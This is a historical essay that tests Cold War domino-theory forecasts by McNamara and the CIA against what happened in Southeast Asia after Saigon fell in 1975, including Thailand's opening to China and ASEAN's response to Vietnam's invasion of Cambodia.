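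By July 1965, when Johnson was deciding whether to send another 100,000 troops, McNamara's forecast had become more definite. According to notes of a White House meeting on 22 July, he expected a US withdrawal to lead to communist domination of Laos, Cambodia, Thailand and Burma, with Malaysia surely affected. He thought communist domination would stop there after two or three years, but he expected large effects elsewhere. The United States would have to give up some bases, Pakistan would move closer to China, Greece and Turkey would turn neutral, and communist agitation would increase in Africa. This forecast is unusually easy to test because McNamara specified how far communist domination would spread and how soon.

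Johnson's government gave the public a simpler version. *Why Viet-Nam?*, a Defense Department film made for soldiers in 1965, compared failing to resist North Vietnam to appeasing Hitler in 1938.

### Governments that gained from the fear

Leaders in Southeast Asia soon learned that American fear of a domino effect could bring them money and arms. Ngoei follows several of them in his chapter *The Vietnam War and the Regional Context*, in a volume edited by Nguyen and Asselin (2024).

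In early 1950 Phibun recognised Bao Dai, the former emperor whom France had installed as head of Vietnam, although he knew that Bao Dai was unpopular there. American aid followed, which raised Phibun's standing in the army and helped him silence his rivals. That July he pushed a resolution through parliament to send Thai troops to Korea. Civilian politicians who wanted good relations with both blocs opposed it, and he later cracked down on them. The aid rewarded an existing ally, but it also strengthened the leaders least likely to accommodate China against their domestic opponents.

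Ferdinand Marcos of the Philippines promised Johnson battalions for Vietnam and obtained tens of millions of dollars, but he sent only a small force and spent most of the money securing his own rule. General Suharto, who took power in Indonesia after the army crushed the communist party there in 1965 and 1966, backed the anti-communist government that seized power in Cambodia in 1970. President Richard Nixon tripled military aid to Indonesia that year.

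Malaysia and Singapore mostly supplied arguments. Tunku Abdul Rahman, the Malaysian prime minister, defended the American intervention in *Foreign Affairs* in July 1965. In a speech in New Zealand that March, Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore said that if Vietnam fell, Cambodia and Thailand would follow, with Malaysia next. In October 1967 he told American television viewers that the communists would then have him "by the throat". Some weeks later, Johnson told a conference of business executives that communist domination was not theoretical for Asians. Nixon also appealed to Asian views in 1970, when he complained that his critics had not talked to the dominoes.

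This testimony has some value because these men knew their own countries and had a great deal to lose. Ngoei believes their fears were sincere. But a slightly worried leader had the same reason to warn of danger as a terrified one, since both would gain from American protection. These leaders also tended to predict that other countries would give way. On 1 July 1970 Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, recorded that Suharto's officials expected every member of the regional association ASEAN except Indonesia to rush to accommodate China if South Vietnam fell.

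These governments' actions are better evidence than their statements. They moved towards the United States rather than hedging between the blocs, and in August 1967 Indonesia, Malaysia, the Philippines, Singapore and Thailand founded ASEAN with a pro-Western outlook. But they did this while half a million American soldiers were fighting or about to fight in Vietnam, so their actions don't show how they would have behaved after an American withdrawal.

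### The memorandum of June 1964

Less than three months after McNamara's forecast became policy, the CIA's Board of National Estimates addressed the domino theory in an assessment that its chairman, Sherman Kent, signed on 9 June. The board was a panel of senior officers and scholars that reviewed the agency's most important forecasts. It assumed the worst case, in which American forces had left Indochina and communist governments ruled both South Vietnam and Laos.

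In the CIA's *Would the Loss of South Vietnam and Laos Precipitate a 'Domino Effect'* (1964), the board rejected the domino theory even in a weaker form than the metaphor's most literal meaning, the speedy collapse of one country after another. It did not expect the other states of the Far East to become communist in rapid succession, and thought that probably no country except Cambodia would succumb quickly. Any further spread would take time, during which events might turn against the communists.

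The board foresaw a "simultaneous, direct effect" on all the nations rather than a shock wave passing from one to the next. This is a common shock, but a milder one than that assumed in the first section's table, because the board expected most countries to change their policies slightly rather than fall. It also expected the effects to vary with each country's circumstances.

It predicted that Thailand would almost certainly shift towards neutrality and cooperate less with Washington. Cambodia's ruler, Prince Sihanouk, already thought a communist victory inevitable and would probably speed up his accommodation with the communists. Burma would change less because it had already cut most of its ties with the United States. Indonesia would grow bolder against Malaysia, and the British, Australian and Malaysian governments would want a clear American promise to help defend Malaysia.

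The board was less worried about the islands. It judged that American power in the region rested on bases from the Philippines to Japan, and that as long as these worked, the United States could probably deter China and North Vietnam from open attack. It expected Filipino nationalists to demand restrictions on the bases, but thought the government's policy would probably not change. Chiang Kai-shek's government on Taiwan would be greatly disheartened but unlikely to seek terms. Neutralist feeling would grow in Japan, and the government there would probably make a few concessions over the bases without changing its policy in any major way.

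Yet the board judged that the loss would be "profoundly damaging" to the American position in the Far East. It expected allies to have less faith in American will and ability to contain communism elsewhere in the region, and more governments to lean towards accommodation. China would gain confidence and prestige, because the result would seem to confirm its claim that local revolutionaries could win without provoking a major war. This would somewhat encourage the more militant movements in poor countries.

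The board expected this damage because the United States had committed itself "persistently, emphatically, and publicly" to saving the two countries. In March, McNamara had treated that commitment as secondary, writing that the regional consequences would probably have followed even without the heavy American involvement, which only made them worse. If the board was right, Washington had itself created much of what it stood to lose in 1964. That is a good reason for caution before making a commitment, but a government that has already made one can easily take it as a reason to keep fighting.

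### The sealed envelope

The CIA returned to the question three years later, when nearly half a million American troops were in Vietnam. Its director, Richard Helms, asked for a quiet review in the summer of 1967. On 12 September he sent Johnson a 33-page paper, *Implications of an Unfavorable Outcome in Vietnam*, in a sealed envelope. In his covering note he said that the paper was not an argument for ending the war, and added "We are not defeatist out here".

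The historian Mark Atwood Lawrence's *The Consequences of Defeat in Vietnam* (2011) gives the fullest account of the paper, which drew on the views of more than thirty CIA officials. They assumed that the United States would make concessions in long negotiations rather than suffer a military rout. They expected the settlement to look like a compromise but to bring the communists to power in South Vietnam, perhaps within a year of the end of the fighting.

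They expected communists to take over Laos and Cambodia as well. They thought anti-communist forces were firmly in control in Malaya, Burma, the Philippines and Indonesia, and would stay so if Washington offered new reassurance. They expected Japan, South Korea and Taiwan to remain in the American camp if similarly reassured. They thought most Western Europeans would understand that the United States had a far greater stake in Europe than in Vietnam, and would not draw false analogies. They expected the Soviet Union to act with its usual caution and draw back if it saw new signs of American resolve. They thought new economic and military aid could probably offset any encouragement to guerrillas elsewhere in the Third World.

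They also went further on prestige than the board had in 1964. They argued that defeat would show that the United States could not crush a revolutionary movement that was large, dedicated, competent and well supported, but would leave American strength intact, and that great powers had often absorbed such setbacks without permanent loss. They thought some governments might even welcome a more balanced American concern for the rest of the world, and concluded that the risks were "probably more limited and controllable than most previous argument has indicated".

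Later readers have taken different things from the paper. Lawrence reads it as a challenge to the assumptions on which Johnson went to war. The State Department historians' *Editorial Note* puts more weight on the harm the paper predicted, including permanent damage to America's international position, dissension at home and instability in Southeast Asia. Brimley and Campbell treat it as a long list of dark possibilities in *The Endgame in Iraq*, a 2007 article that reused the paper's text with "Iraq" in place of "Vietnam". The famous sentence compares the risks with what others had been predicting. Because they had predicted the loss of a region and the weakening of every American alliance, the risks could be much smaller than that and still be considerable.

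The CIA's view did not change much afterwards. *Southeast Asia after Vietnam* (*NIE 50 68*), an estimate of November 1968, noted that communist parties in the region had fared poorly. The region's leaders were often preoccupied with one another. Sihanouk feared the Thais and the Vietnamese, while Malaysia and the Philippines were quarrelling over Sabah, on Borneo.

### Why neither paper changed policy

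William Bundy, the assistant secretary of state for the Far East, had the memorandum added to the papers for a meeting in Rusk's conference room on 15 June 1964, six days after Kent signed it, so secrecy cannot explain what happened that year. But the memorandum gave the officials little reason to change course. Someone who cared mainly about credibility could accept all its country forecasts, read that defeat would be profoundly damaging, and conclude that the United States had to win.

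Johnson also faced an election in November 1964, and he remembered how the loss of China had hurt Truman. If Saigon fell, Republicans could still attack him for it even if Japan and the Philippines stayed loyal, as forecast. But he didn't want a large war either. In June 1964 he told the former official David Lilienthal that using troops was "the very last thing we want to do".

Once American troops were fighting, officials asked how to win the war rather than whether the stakes justified it. Lawrence finds no other detailed official study of the consequences of defeat between 1965 and the end of Johnson's presidency. Officials who raised the subject risked looking defeatist. Vice President Hubert Humphrey sent Johnson a critical memorandum on Vietnam in February 1965 and had no part in Vietnam policy for the rest of the year, according to the National Security Archive's *A Retrospective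 Preface Thirty-five Years Later*.

Helms left any further circulation of the 1967 paper to the president, which kept it out of the argument. McNamara, who was by then losing faith in the war, urged Johnson on 1 November to change the bombing policy and put more effort into negotiations. He did not see the paper, the one official study in which defeat was judged bearable, until years later, when he was researching his memoirs.

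Johnson left no clear record of what he thought of the paper Helms sent him. It was one of a great many documents, as Lawrence notes in *Changing Course in Vietnam — or Not*, and plenty of the others contained assurances that he could still achieve his aims. On the day Helms sent it, Johnson told the Army's chief of staff that the government should say the enemy could not hold up under the pressure. The paper's scenario, in which the communists took over within about a year, was also of no use to a president who might have to seek re-election in 1968.

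Policymakers also had some grounds for distrusting the CIA. In early 1963 its director, John McCone, rejected a gloomy draft estimate on South Vietnam and told his analysts to consult senior policymakers. The final version opened with the judgement that communist progress "has been blunted", and within weeks the country was in crisis. In *CIA and the Vietnam Policymakers*, Ford concludes that policymakers often ignored prescient judgements from the agency, and at other times were pleased by judgements that proved wrong. He drafted many of the estimates himself and warns that this may colour his account. According to an article published by the CIA, analysts were always in danger of becoming fixed in their pessimism, and a few of the agency's judgements on Vietnam were badly wrong.

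### The case for the officials

Officials who disagreed with the analysts had better arguments than the metaphor of falling dominoes. In 1964, the strongest concerned Indonesia. It was the fifth most populous country in the world and had the third largest communist party, and Sukarno was aligned with China and fighting Malaysia. If the Americans had left Vietnam then, a government in Bangkok or Kuala Lumpur would have had hostile powers on two sides. By September 1967, when the second paper was written, the Indonesian army had destroyed the party and removed Sukarno, and the region was much safer than the one McNamara had faced. It would be unfair to use that paper to show that he was wrong in 1964.

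Suharto's rise is also a reason to ask why the war went on. McNamara admitted decades later that he and his colleagues had failed to grasp how much it reduced the American stake in Vietnam.

Rostow, Lee and others answered that the war was giving the rest of Asia time to grow stronger. Ngoei's history of the region gives this argument only limited support. The main communist rebellion in the Philippines had collapsed by 1954, and by the late 1950s Malaya's guerrillas had fewer than 800 hard-core fighters left, on the Thai border. Both governments had beaten their own communists, with American or British help, before Johnson sent combat troops to Vietnam. The argument is more plausible for the years around 1965, when the outcome in Indonesia was still uncertain, but it needs evidence that Indonesia's generals would have acted differently if the Americans had left Vietnam.

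Rostow, by then national security adviser, made a different argument on 20 September 1967, eight days after Helms sent his paper. With Johnson prompting him, he told a group of Australian broadcasters that withdrawal would first cause a profound political crisis in the United States. Isolationists would prevail, the Soviet Union and China would take advantage of American divisions to act, and NATO "could never hold up". In this version the first domino is American public opinion, and the alliances with Thailand and Japan could fail even if both countries wanted to stay loyal, because Congress might no longer pay to defend them.

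Rostow's view was closer to the CIA paper than it sounds, since the paper also treated a loss of American self-confidence as the main danger. According to the paper, skilful leadership could manage this loss, but Rostow disagreed. Experts on Southeast Asia had no special ability to settle the disagreement, because it was about the United States.

Some CIA work supported the fear that success would embolden the communist powers. When the Soviet premier, Aleksei Kosygin, visited Hanoi in February 1965, CIA analysts wrote that Soviet leaders wanted to share and guide what they believed to be "a Communist bandwagon". Gardner considers this paper an anomaly among the estimates, but it shows that reasonable people with access to the intelligence could conclude that the Soviet government was trying to profit from a victory it expected.

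Helms's paper also described the consequences of defeat but did not estimate the chance of avoiding it, which a president needed to know as well. Helms told Johnson that the paper had no bearing on whether to accept such an outcome. A president who thought he had a good chance of winning could agree with all of it and keep fighting. The paper called the view ahead "hazy and kaleidoscopic", and Johnson would have taken the blame if its predictions were wrong.

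### The forecasts side by side

All these forecasts were conditional on an American failure in Vietnam. The table sets McNamara's beside those of the CIA's analysts.

| Place | McNamara, March 1964 and July 1965 | CIA, June 1964 and September 1967 |
|---|---|---|
| Laos | Communist | Communist (assumed in 1964, predicted in 1967) |
| Cambodia | Communist | 1964: accommodation, possibly a quick fall; 1967: communist |
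| Thailand | 1964: might hold for a time without help; 1965: lost within two or three years | 1964: neutral, with less cooperation |
| Burma | 1964: accommodation that ends American influence; 1965: lost | 1964: little change; 1967: stays non-communist |
| Malaysia | 1964: Indonesia takes it over; 1965: "surely" affected | 1964: seeks an American promise of defence; 1967: stays non-communist |
| Indonesia | 1964: likely to become communist later | 1964: bolder against Malaysia; 1967: stays non-communist |
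| Philippines | 1964: shaky | 1964: policy unchanged; 1967: stays non-communist |
| Japan | 1964: under much greater threat; 1965: strong ripple effects | 1964: small concessions on bases; 1967: stays aligned |
| Taiwan | 1964: under much greater threat | 1964: disheartened, but unlikely to seek terms; 1967: stays aligned |
| Europe | 1965: Greece and Turkey turn neutral | 1967: most allies understand the difference in stakes |
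| Revolutionary movements elsewhere | 1965: more agitation in Africa | 1964: some encouragement; 1967: American aid can offset it |

The outcomes in Laos and Cambodia cannot show which side was right, because both sides expected to lose those countries. Thailand is the most informative case. A communist government in Bangkok within three years would have supported McNamara's 1965 forecast, while a neutral but non-communist Thailand would have supported the CIA's 1964 forecast. Burma and Malaysia are also fairly good tests. Using Japan as a test requires first deciding how large a concession over bases would count as a success for the theory.

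By the time the communists won in Saigon in 1975, Indonesia had been anti-communist for almost a decade. Events after 1975 are therefore a fairer test of the 1967 paper than of anything written in 1964 or 1965. The CIA's analysts said the loyalty of several allies would depend on what Washington did after a defeat, so if one of those allies had changed sides, the analysts could have blamed a lack of American reassurance.

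## Southeast Asia after the fall of Saigon in 1975

North Vietnamese troops took Saigon on 30 April 1975. The last American combat troops had left two years earlier, and when the South Vietnamese army collapsed, Washington sent helicopters to evacuate people but did not fight. In 1967 CIA analysts had assumed that a defeat would come slowly and look like a compromise. Instead it was fast and complete, which surprised Indonesia's leaders more than the defeat itself, according to Brookings' *The fall of Saigon* (2015). If losing Vietnam could start a wider collapse, a rout was more likely to do so than a negotiated settlement.

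The table sets the position at the end of 1979 beside the earlier forecasts.

| Place | Position at the end of 1979 | McNamara, 1964 and 1965 | CIA, 1964 and 1967 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambodia | Communist since April 1975; occupied by Vietnam since January 1979 | Right | Right |
| Laos | Communist since December 1975 | Right | Right |
| Thailand | Not communist; American combat forces gone since 1976; working with China against Vietnam | Wrong | Right until 1978 |
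| Burma | Not communist; neutral | Wrong | Right |
| Malaysia | Not communist; recognised China in 1974 | Wrong about an Indonesian takeover | Right |
| Singapore | Not communist; no diplomatic relations with China | No separate forecast | No separate forecast |
| Indonesia | Anti-communist; relations with China frozen since 1967 | Wrong | Right in 1967 |
| Philippines | American ally with American bases; recognised China in 1975 | Too vague to score | Mostly right |
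| Japan | American ally | Too vague to score | Right |
| South Korea | American ally | Too vague to score | Right |
| Taiwan | Not communist; lost American recognition in 1979 | Too vague to score | Right |

Cambodia and Laos were the only places on this list to come under communist governments. Moïse notes that the most modest versions of the domino theory predicted falls only as far as Thailand, so even those were wrong if a fall means a communist government. Taiwan's worst loss came from Washington's decision to exchange ambassadors with Beijing, not from frightened neighbours.

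McNamara's score deserves some leniency, because he was forecasting the results of a defeat ten years earlier.

### Cambodia and Laos

Phnom Penh, the Cambodian capital, fell on 17 April 1975, thirteen days before Saigon, whereas the domino theory would have South Vietnam fall first. The Khmer Rouge, the Cambodian communists, had begun their final offensive against the capital on 1 January, when the South Vietnamese government still held all its major cities. A defender of the theory could answer that South Vietnam was visibly collapsing by late March and that Cambodians could see what was coming, but by then the offensive had been under way for nearly three months.

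The two countries were also parts of one war. North Vietnam moved soldiers and supplies to the South through eastern Laos and Cambodia, and Prince Sihanouk let North Vietnamese troops shelter in Cambodia. General Lon Nol overthrew him in March 1970. American and South Vietnamese troops invaded the next month to attack the communist bases. Sihanouk, in exile in Beijing, allied with the Khmer Rouge. For the next two years, North Vietnamese soldiers did much of the fighting against Lon Nol's army while the Khmer Rouge built up their own. The White House's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) records Lee Kuan Yew telling President Gerald Ford on 8 May 1975 that the Khmer Rouge would never have succeeded if Sihanouk had not swung Cambodia to them.

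Laos seems to fit the domino theory better. Its communists, the Pathet Lao, had shared power in a coalition since April 1974. After Phnom Penh and Saigon fell, leading anti-communist ministers and generals fled to Thailand, and the Pathet Lao took over with hardly any fighting. In December they abolished the monarchy. The news of those defeats clearly mattered, but the Pathet Lao already controlled most of the country and half the ministries, and North Vietnamese troops supported them.

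The three communist victories of 1975 are not three separate pieces of evidence for the theory. All three governments were fighting North Vietnam's army or forces it had helped to build, in a war that crossed borders. They also suffered a common shock when Congress ended the bombing of Indochina in August 1973 and they lost American air support. The record supports the narrowest version of the theory, in which a communist army attacks neighbouring countries or arms rebels there. That version held where North Vietnamese soldiers were already fighting.

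The communist advance stopped at the borders of former French Indochina, and local history helps to explain why. In Vietnam, the communists had led the war for independence, and the Laotian and Cambodian parties grew out of the same movement. In Malaya, the Philippines and Indonesia, the communists' rivals had taken power. The political scientist Jerome Slater argued in a 1987 article on Central America that revolutions depend mainly on conditions within each country. He was also sceptical of the domino theory in his study of Vietnam, *The Domino Theory and International Politics* (1993).

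### Why Thailand recognised China

Thailand is the hardest case for critics of the domino theory to explain. On 1 July 1975, two months after Saigon fell, Prime Minister Kukrit Pramoj opened diplomatic relations with China during a visit to Beijing. His government also insisted that the United States withdraw its 25,000 troops and 350 aircraft, and by July 1976 only a few hundred advisers remained. In August 1976 the next government's foreign minister went to Hanoi and agreed to establish relations with Vietnam.

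Some Thais explained such steps in domino terms. According to Khaosod English's *Saigon's Fall at 50* (2025), the opposition leader, Seni Pramoj, said that Thailand could no longer dream that Bangkok would stay standing after Saigon fell. He wanted relations with China, Cambodia and Vietnam, and said an American withdrawal would be beneficial. Seni, who was prime minister a year later, recommended accommodation because he expected the worst, much as American officials had feared.

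However, Thailand's opening to China began before Saigon fell. History News Network's *America's Retreat from Asia Will Have Consequences* (2018) recounts that in 1968, after President Johnson announced he would not run again, the Thai foreign minister said nobody should blame Thailand if it sought an accommodation with Beijing. In July 1969 Nixon announced on Guam that Asian allies would have to provide most of the manpower for their own defence. Tej Bunnag, a Thai diplomat who worked on relations with China, told The Nation (2020) that this was a critical moment for Thailand. He also said that senior officials had considered recognition for a long time and that Washington did not influence the decision. Still, Nixon's visit to Beijing in 1972 made it much easier for an American ally to go there.

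Oil brought the Thai and Chinese governments together. *A Diplomatic Transformation*, a chapter in Jittipat Poonkham's history of Thai diplomacy, describes how Chatichai Choonhavan, then deputy foreign minister, went to Beijing in December 1973, after oil prices had soared. Premier Zhou Enlai sold him 50,000 tons of diesel at a "friendship price". A year later Thailand repealed its ban on trade with China. On 19 March 1975, six weeks before Saigon fell, Kukrit announced plans to recognise China and send the American troops home within a year. He was completing a policy that earlier Thai governments had begun, though he may have guessed how the war would end, since the South Vietnamese had begun their disastrous retreat from the central highlands a few days earlier.

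Brookings gives three reasons for the Thai decision. Thai leaders feared a united Vietnam with influence in Laos and Cambodia, and hoped China would help counter it. They also wanted China to reduce or end its support for communist rebels in Thailand, and they saw economic benefits. The first reason was balancing against Vietnam and the second was accommodation with China, but none of the three was a wish to join the side that had just won in Saigon.

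Chatichai, by then foreign minister, saw ties with Beijing as a counterweight to North Vietnam and possibly to the Soviet Union. Kukrit leaned more toward accommodation. On 1 May 1975 he told visitors from the American National War College that China would not invade Thailand but would like to be its "big brother" again, with the sort of influence the United States had held there ten to fifteen years earlier.

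China had not demanded that the American forces leave, although their departure looks like a concession to Beijing. Zhou did not ask for a quick withdrawal when he met Chatichai in 1973, because he was more worried about the Soviet navy. Kukrit thought the Chinese would prefer the Americans to stay. The pressure to withdraw came mainly from within Thailand. A popular uprising in October 1973 had brought down the military government that had worked closely with Washington, and student groups wanted the bases closed.

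In May 1975, without consulting Kukrit's government, the United States used the Thai airfield at U-Tapao in an operation to recover the *Mayaguez*, an American ship that Cambodia had seized. Thailand protested and recalled its ambassador, Anand Panyarachun, who told Kissinger that his government objected to the procedure but not to the result. In later talks, the Thais insisted on legal jurisdiction over the remaining Americans and a ban on using American resources in Thailand to threaten any other nation. These demands were about sovereignty, and a government could make them without expecting a communist victory.

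Relations with Hanoi were a clearer case of accommodation, and Thais disagreed about them. Right-wing parties in Seni's coalition opposed the agreement, and Khaosod English reports that the foreign minister had to send three telegrams from Hanoi before the cabinet approved it. On 6 October 1976 police and right-wing militias killed dozens of students at a university in Bangkok, and the army seized power that evening. The new government was fiercely anti-communist. *A Diplomatic Transformation* links the violence to the elite's anxiety about the American withdrawal and Thailand's new friendliness with communist powers. The communist victories in neighbouring countries thus contributed to a reaction against communism in Thailand. That reaction was partly self-defeating, because several thousand students and activists fled to join the communist guerrillas.

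In 1975 and 1976, Thailand accommodated both communist neighbours and tried to use one of them to balance the other. The CIA's 1964 forecast of a more neutral Thailand was roughly right for about three years. An official who expected Thailand to join the communist camp would have been wrong, partly because the communist states no longer formed a single camp.

### China as an insurance agent

Lee Kuan Yew had publicly defended the domino theory for a decade when he met Ford in Washington a week after Saigon fell. According to the White House memorandum, he was gloomy about mainland Southeast Asia. He told Ford that Laos was "a goner" and that the Thais would fight for three to five years with American help. If the Thais could not stop the rebellion in their northeast, he said, they would come to terms with China, their "insurance agent". He expected the North Vietnamese and Chinese to send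 weapons and pamphlets south rather than armies.

The next day Lee sounded more alarmed. According to the Department of Defense's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975), he told Defense Secretary James Schlesinger that the North Vietnamese could move all the way to Singapore. He said the Singaporeans did not expect the United States to act if this happened, but they did expect China to, "and that is what is protecting us". Lee had reason to exaggerate to get more out of his hosts, and may have done so. But the region's best-known believer in the domino theory was now relying on one communist power to hold back another, which makes little sense if each communist victory strengthens a single opponent.

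Lee also expected China to demand concessions and eventually control the north of the Malay Peninsula, but it never did. Singapore did not establish diplomatic relations with Beijing until 1990, the same year Indonesia restored its own, so there was no general rush to seek protection through ties with China.

Malaysia recognised China in May 1974, eleven months before Saigon fell. The Malaysians expected the American withdrawal from Southeast Asia to be almost complete by 1975, and they had promoted the idea of a neutral region since the start of the decade. Burma's leader, Ne Win, visited Beijing in November 1975, where the two governments repeated their promises of coexistence and non-interference, and Burma remained neutral afterwards.

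In the Philippines, President Ferdinand Marcos had said in 1968 that Manila might have to accommodate Beijing if the Americans left Asia. He recognised China in June 1975. That September his foreign secretary, Carlos Romulo, told Kissinger that he and his Thai counterpart had agreed to wind up SEATO, the anti-communist alliance organisation founded in 1954, without discussing the Manila Pact. The two governments thus kept the pact, SEATO's founding treaty, which contained the American promise to help defend Thailand and the Philippines. Marcos had widened his options but remained an American ally, keeping the huge American bases and signing an amended agreement on their use in January 1979.

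*An Imperial Recessional*, an essay published soon after the war by ISI, a conservative American educational organisation, defended the domino theory as partly vindicated by these events. It conceded that the image of toppling states had always been too simple, but pointed out that Thailand, Indonesia, Malaysia and Singapore were moving towards accommodation with Hanoi, that the Philippines was shedding its image as an American client, and that Japan and South Korea doubted American guarantees. This was a fair description of 1975, but whether these shifts amounted to a lasting realignment depended on what the governments would do when Vietnam next used force.

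### From Bali to the war in Cambodia

At first, most ASEAN governments thought Hanoi would be too busy absorbing South Vietnam to do much beyond controlling Laos. But they feared that its victory would inspire guerrillas in Thailand and Malaysia, and that Hanoi would give them more support. On 6 May 1975, Malaysia's Ghazali Shafie said in a broadcast that the domino theory had no practical relevance to Southeast Asia, though he admitted that governments in the region had once believed it. Brookings explains that he wanted to calm people and prevent a self-fulfilling prophecy. Before 1975, leaders in the region could gain American aid by predicting a collapse. After Saigon fell, such predictions might frighten their own citizens and investors, so Ghazali's denial is no better as evidence than Lee's earlier warnings.

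The fall of Saigon also led ASEAN to hold its first summit, at Bali on 23 and 24 February 1976. The five leaders signed a treaty promising not to interfere in one another's affairs and to settle disputes peacefully. They drew closer without forming a military alliance, and they left the treaty open to the other Southeast Asian states, including Vietnam, which offered Hanoi a way to coexist with them. Indonesia's president, Suharto, was plainly not looking to replace the United States as his patron. His government asked Washington to help modernise its armed forces, and President Ford visited Jakarta in December 1975. Indonesia invaded East Timor hours after Ford left.

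Vietnam invaded Cambodia on 25 December 1978, after Khmer Rouge raids on Vietnamese villages, and took Phnom Penh two weeks later. It had signed a friendship treaty with the Soviet Union in November. This was very close to what Eisenhower's generation had feared. A large, experienced communist army with Soviet backing stood on the Thai border, and the American troops had gone home. If small states tend to join a threatening neighbour, Thailand had strong reason to join Vietnam.

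After Vietnam invaded Cambodia, Thailand opposed Vietnam rather than accommodating it as the domino theory predicted. Thailand let China send weapons across its territory to the Khmer Rouge, who were still fighting in western Cambodia. China attacked Vietnam's northern provinces in February 1979 and withdrew after about a month. ASEAN condemned the invasion of Cambodia and campaigned successfully at the United Nations to stop the government Vietnam had installed in Phnom Penh from taking Cambodia's seat.

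China also abandoned the Thai communists. Zhou had told a Thai minister in 1974 that Beijing no longer had reason to support them, although a Thai diplomat doubted that the assurance was so clear. The aid continued after Thailand recognized the People's Republic. In 1979 the rebels' radio station in southern China went off the air. Thailand got what it wanted from China four years after opening an embassy in Beijing, once the two countries had a common enemy.

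ASEAN's members responded differently. Indonesia and Malaysia feared China more than Vietnam, and in 1980 their leaders suggested recognising Vietnam's security interests in Cambodia if it loosened its ties with Moscow. Thailand, which had Vietnamese soldiers on its border, took the hardest line. This fits Walt's theory of balancing against threats. But Thailand had China as a partner, so its behaviour in 1979 does not show what it would have done alone.

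ASEAN's balancing against Vietnam involved a terrible moral compromise. It defended the Khmer Rouge's claim to represent Cambodia, although they had killed well over a million people, because they were the strongest force fighting Vietnam. Ten years after the fall of Saigon, the Los Angeles Times' *Thailand, Other U.S. Allies Report Booming Economies* reported about 160,000 Vietnamese troops in Cambodia and 45,000 in Laos. The Soviet Union was sending Vietnam some $2 billion a year and using the former American base at Cam Ranh Bay. These were real gains for Moscow, but they had also united Vietnam's neighbours, China and the United States against it.

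### The argument that the war bought time

The best defence of the American war accepts nearly all of this. Walt Rostow and Lee Kuan Yew argued that the war gave the rest of Southeast Asia time to grow strong. If they were right, those countries withstood the fall of Saigon in 1975 because they were stronger than they had been in 1965.

*A War Misconceived, but Not Pointless* (Los Angeles Times, 1995), published for the twentieth anniversary of Saigon's fall, argues that without American intervention Hanoi would have controlled South Vietnam by 1965 at the latest. At that time, Indonesia was heading for a showdown between its army and its communist party, and China was about to begin the Cultural Revolution and was calling for revolution everywhere. The article argues that Laos and Cambodia would have fallen with South Vietnam, the rebels in northeast Thailand would have had friendly territory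 behind them, and Lee Kuan Yew might have lost to Singapore's communists. By 1975, Indonesia was stable and its neighbours were growing rapidly. The article concedes that nobody can prove that the war caused this improvement.

Daljit Singh, a researcher in Singapore, makes a related case in Fulcrum's *The Vietnam War and US Security Policy on the Asia-Pacific* (2025), with more weight on diplomacy. He argues that the war lasted long enough for relations between China and the Soviet Union to collapse and for Nixon, partly because of the failures in Vietnam, to seek an understanding with Beijing. By the late 1970s China was helping to contain Vietnam, whereas a communist victory in 1965 would have come while Beijing was still Hanoi's ally.

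On the economic argument, a doctoral dissertation, *The "Buying time" concept in Southeast Asia* (2024), finds that the American war effort contributed significantly to development in Singapore and Indonesia but not in Malaysia, so Malaysia's growth needs another explanation. The dissertation also shows that, before "buying time" became an interpretation of history, the three governments used it as a policy. From 1967 they invoked the idea to urge the United States and Britain to keep their forces and money in the region. The argument may still be true, but many of the people who later testified that the war had bought time had earlier asked for that support.

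The argument matters because it blocks the quickest refutation of the domino theory. If the chance of further countries falling after a defeat was 50 percent in 1965 and 5 percent in 1975, we would expect them to survive after 1975. We would expect the same if the chance had been 5 percent all along. To decide between these possibilities, we have to examine what made the region safer and whether the war was responsible.

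### What made the region safer

The communists in the Philippines and Malaya were defeated too early for the war to explain it, and so was the left in Singapore. Lee jailed his leading left-wing opponents without trial in February 1963 and won an election that September. Ngoei's chapter in Nguyen and Asselin dates the dominance of Lee's party from those arrests. The suggestion that Lee might have lost if South Vietnam had fallen in 1965, two years later, therefore holds only if a communist victory there would have revived a movement whose leaders were in prison.

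Britain, not the United States, did the most to protect Malaysia from Sukarno. It mobilised about 60,000 military personnel and more than a quarter of its navy for the conflict. Those forces might well have stayed if Saigon had fallen in 1965, though Britain decided a few years later that it could not afford to keep them there.

Indonesia is the most important case. Singh makes the argument used by defenders of the war, that the American intervention of March 1965 strengthened the confidence of the Indonesian generals, who crushed the communist party after six of their colleagues were killed on 1 October. Howland, who had served at the American embassy in Jakarta, rejected this claim in *The Lessons of the September 30 Affair*, an article he wrote for a CIA journal about five years after the killings. He thought the affair was entirely Indonesian.

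Howland reconstructs the moment when General Suharto broke with Sukarno. Early that afternoon, Suharto was in his headquarters with two platoons he could rely on, surrounded by two battalions that had supported the killings. A junior officer brought Sukarno's order to hand command of the army to a general whom Suharto disliked and believed to be close to the communists. Suharto was furious. He refused, and sent back word that Sukarno should leave the air base where he was staying because the army was about to attack it. Howland attributes this response to Suharto's anger, fear for his own life and loyalty to murdered friends, and sees no sign that he was thinking about Vietnam.

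Howland adds that China could not have saved the Indonesian communists because it had no way to transport an army to Java. His argument is persuasive about that day but less so about the following months, when the army destroyed the party and Suharto had time to consider events abroad. American support did matter then, but it took other forms. The United States had trained and equipped Indonesian officers for years, and the generals asked for covert aid after the killings. The CIA's *Memorandum Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency* (1965) shows that on 9 November the agency's officers were still unsure whether Suharto's group would last.

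A communist victory in Saigon might have made Indonesia's generals more willing to compromise with the communists, or it might have frightened them into acting sooner. At least half a million people died in the massacres of 1965 and 1966, so anyone who credits the war in Vietnam with keeping Indonesia from becoming communist should also count those deaths among its consequences.

The quarrel between China and the Soviet Union was public by the early 1960s. The 1995 Los Angeles Times article suggests that arguments over how to respond to the Americans in Vietnam made it worse, which is plausible. But the war also gave both powers a reason to keep helping Hanoi, and China sent more than 300,000 soldiers to North Vietnam to build roads and man anti-aircraft guns. China and Vietnam became open enemies only after the Americans had left, so the war may have delayed the rivalry that later did much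 to protect Thailand. However, China was far more radical in 1966 than in 1979 and might have been a worse protector then.

### If the Americans had left earlier

The answer depends heavily on the date of the withdrawal. In early 1965, with Indonesia's future still open, a communist victory in Saigon might have affected both Indonesia and Thailand, and later events cannot rule this out. By the end of 1966 the danger in Indonesia had passed, and Nixon wrote in October 1967 that the war had already given non-communist Asia the time it needed. About two-thirds of the 58,000 Americans who died in Vietnam died after 1967. Even if Rostow and Lee were right about 1965, their argument does little to justify the fighting after 1967, unless the extra years brought a change comparable to Indonesia's.

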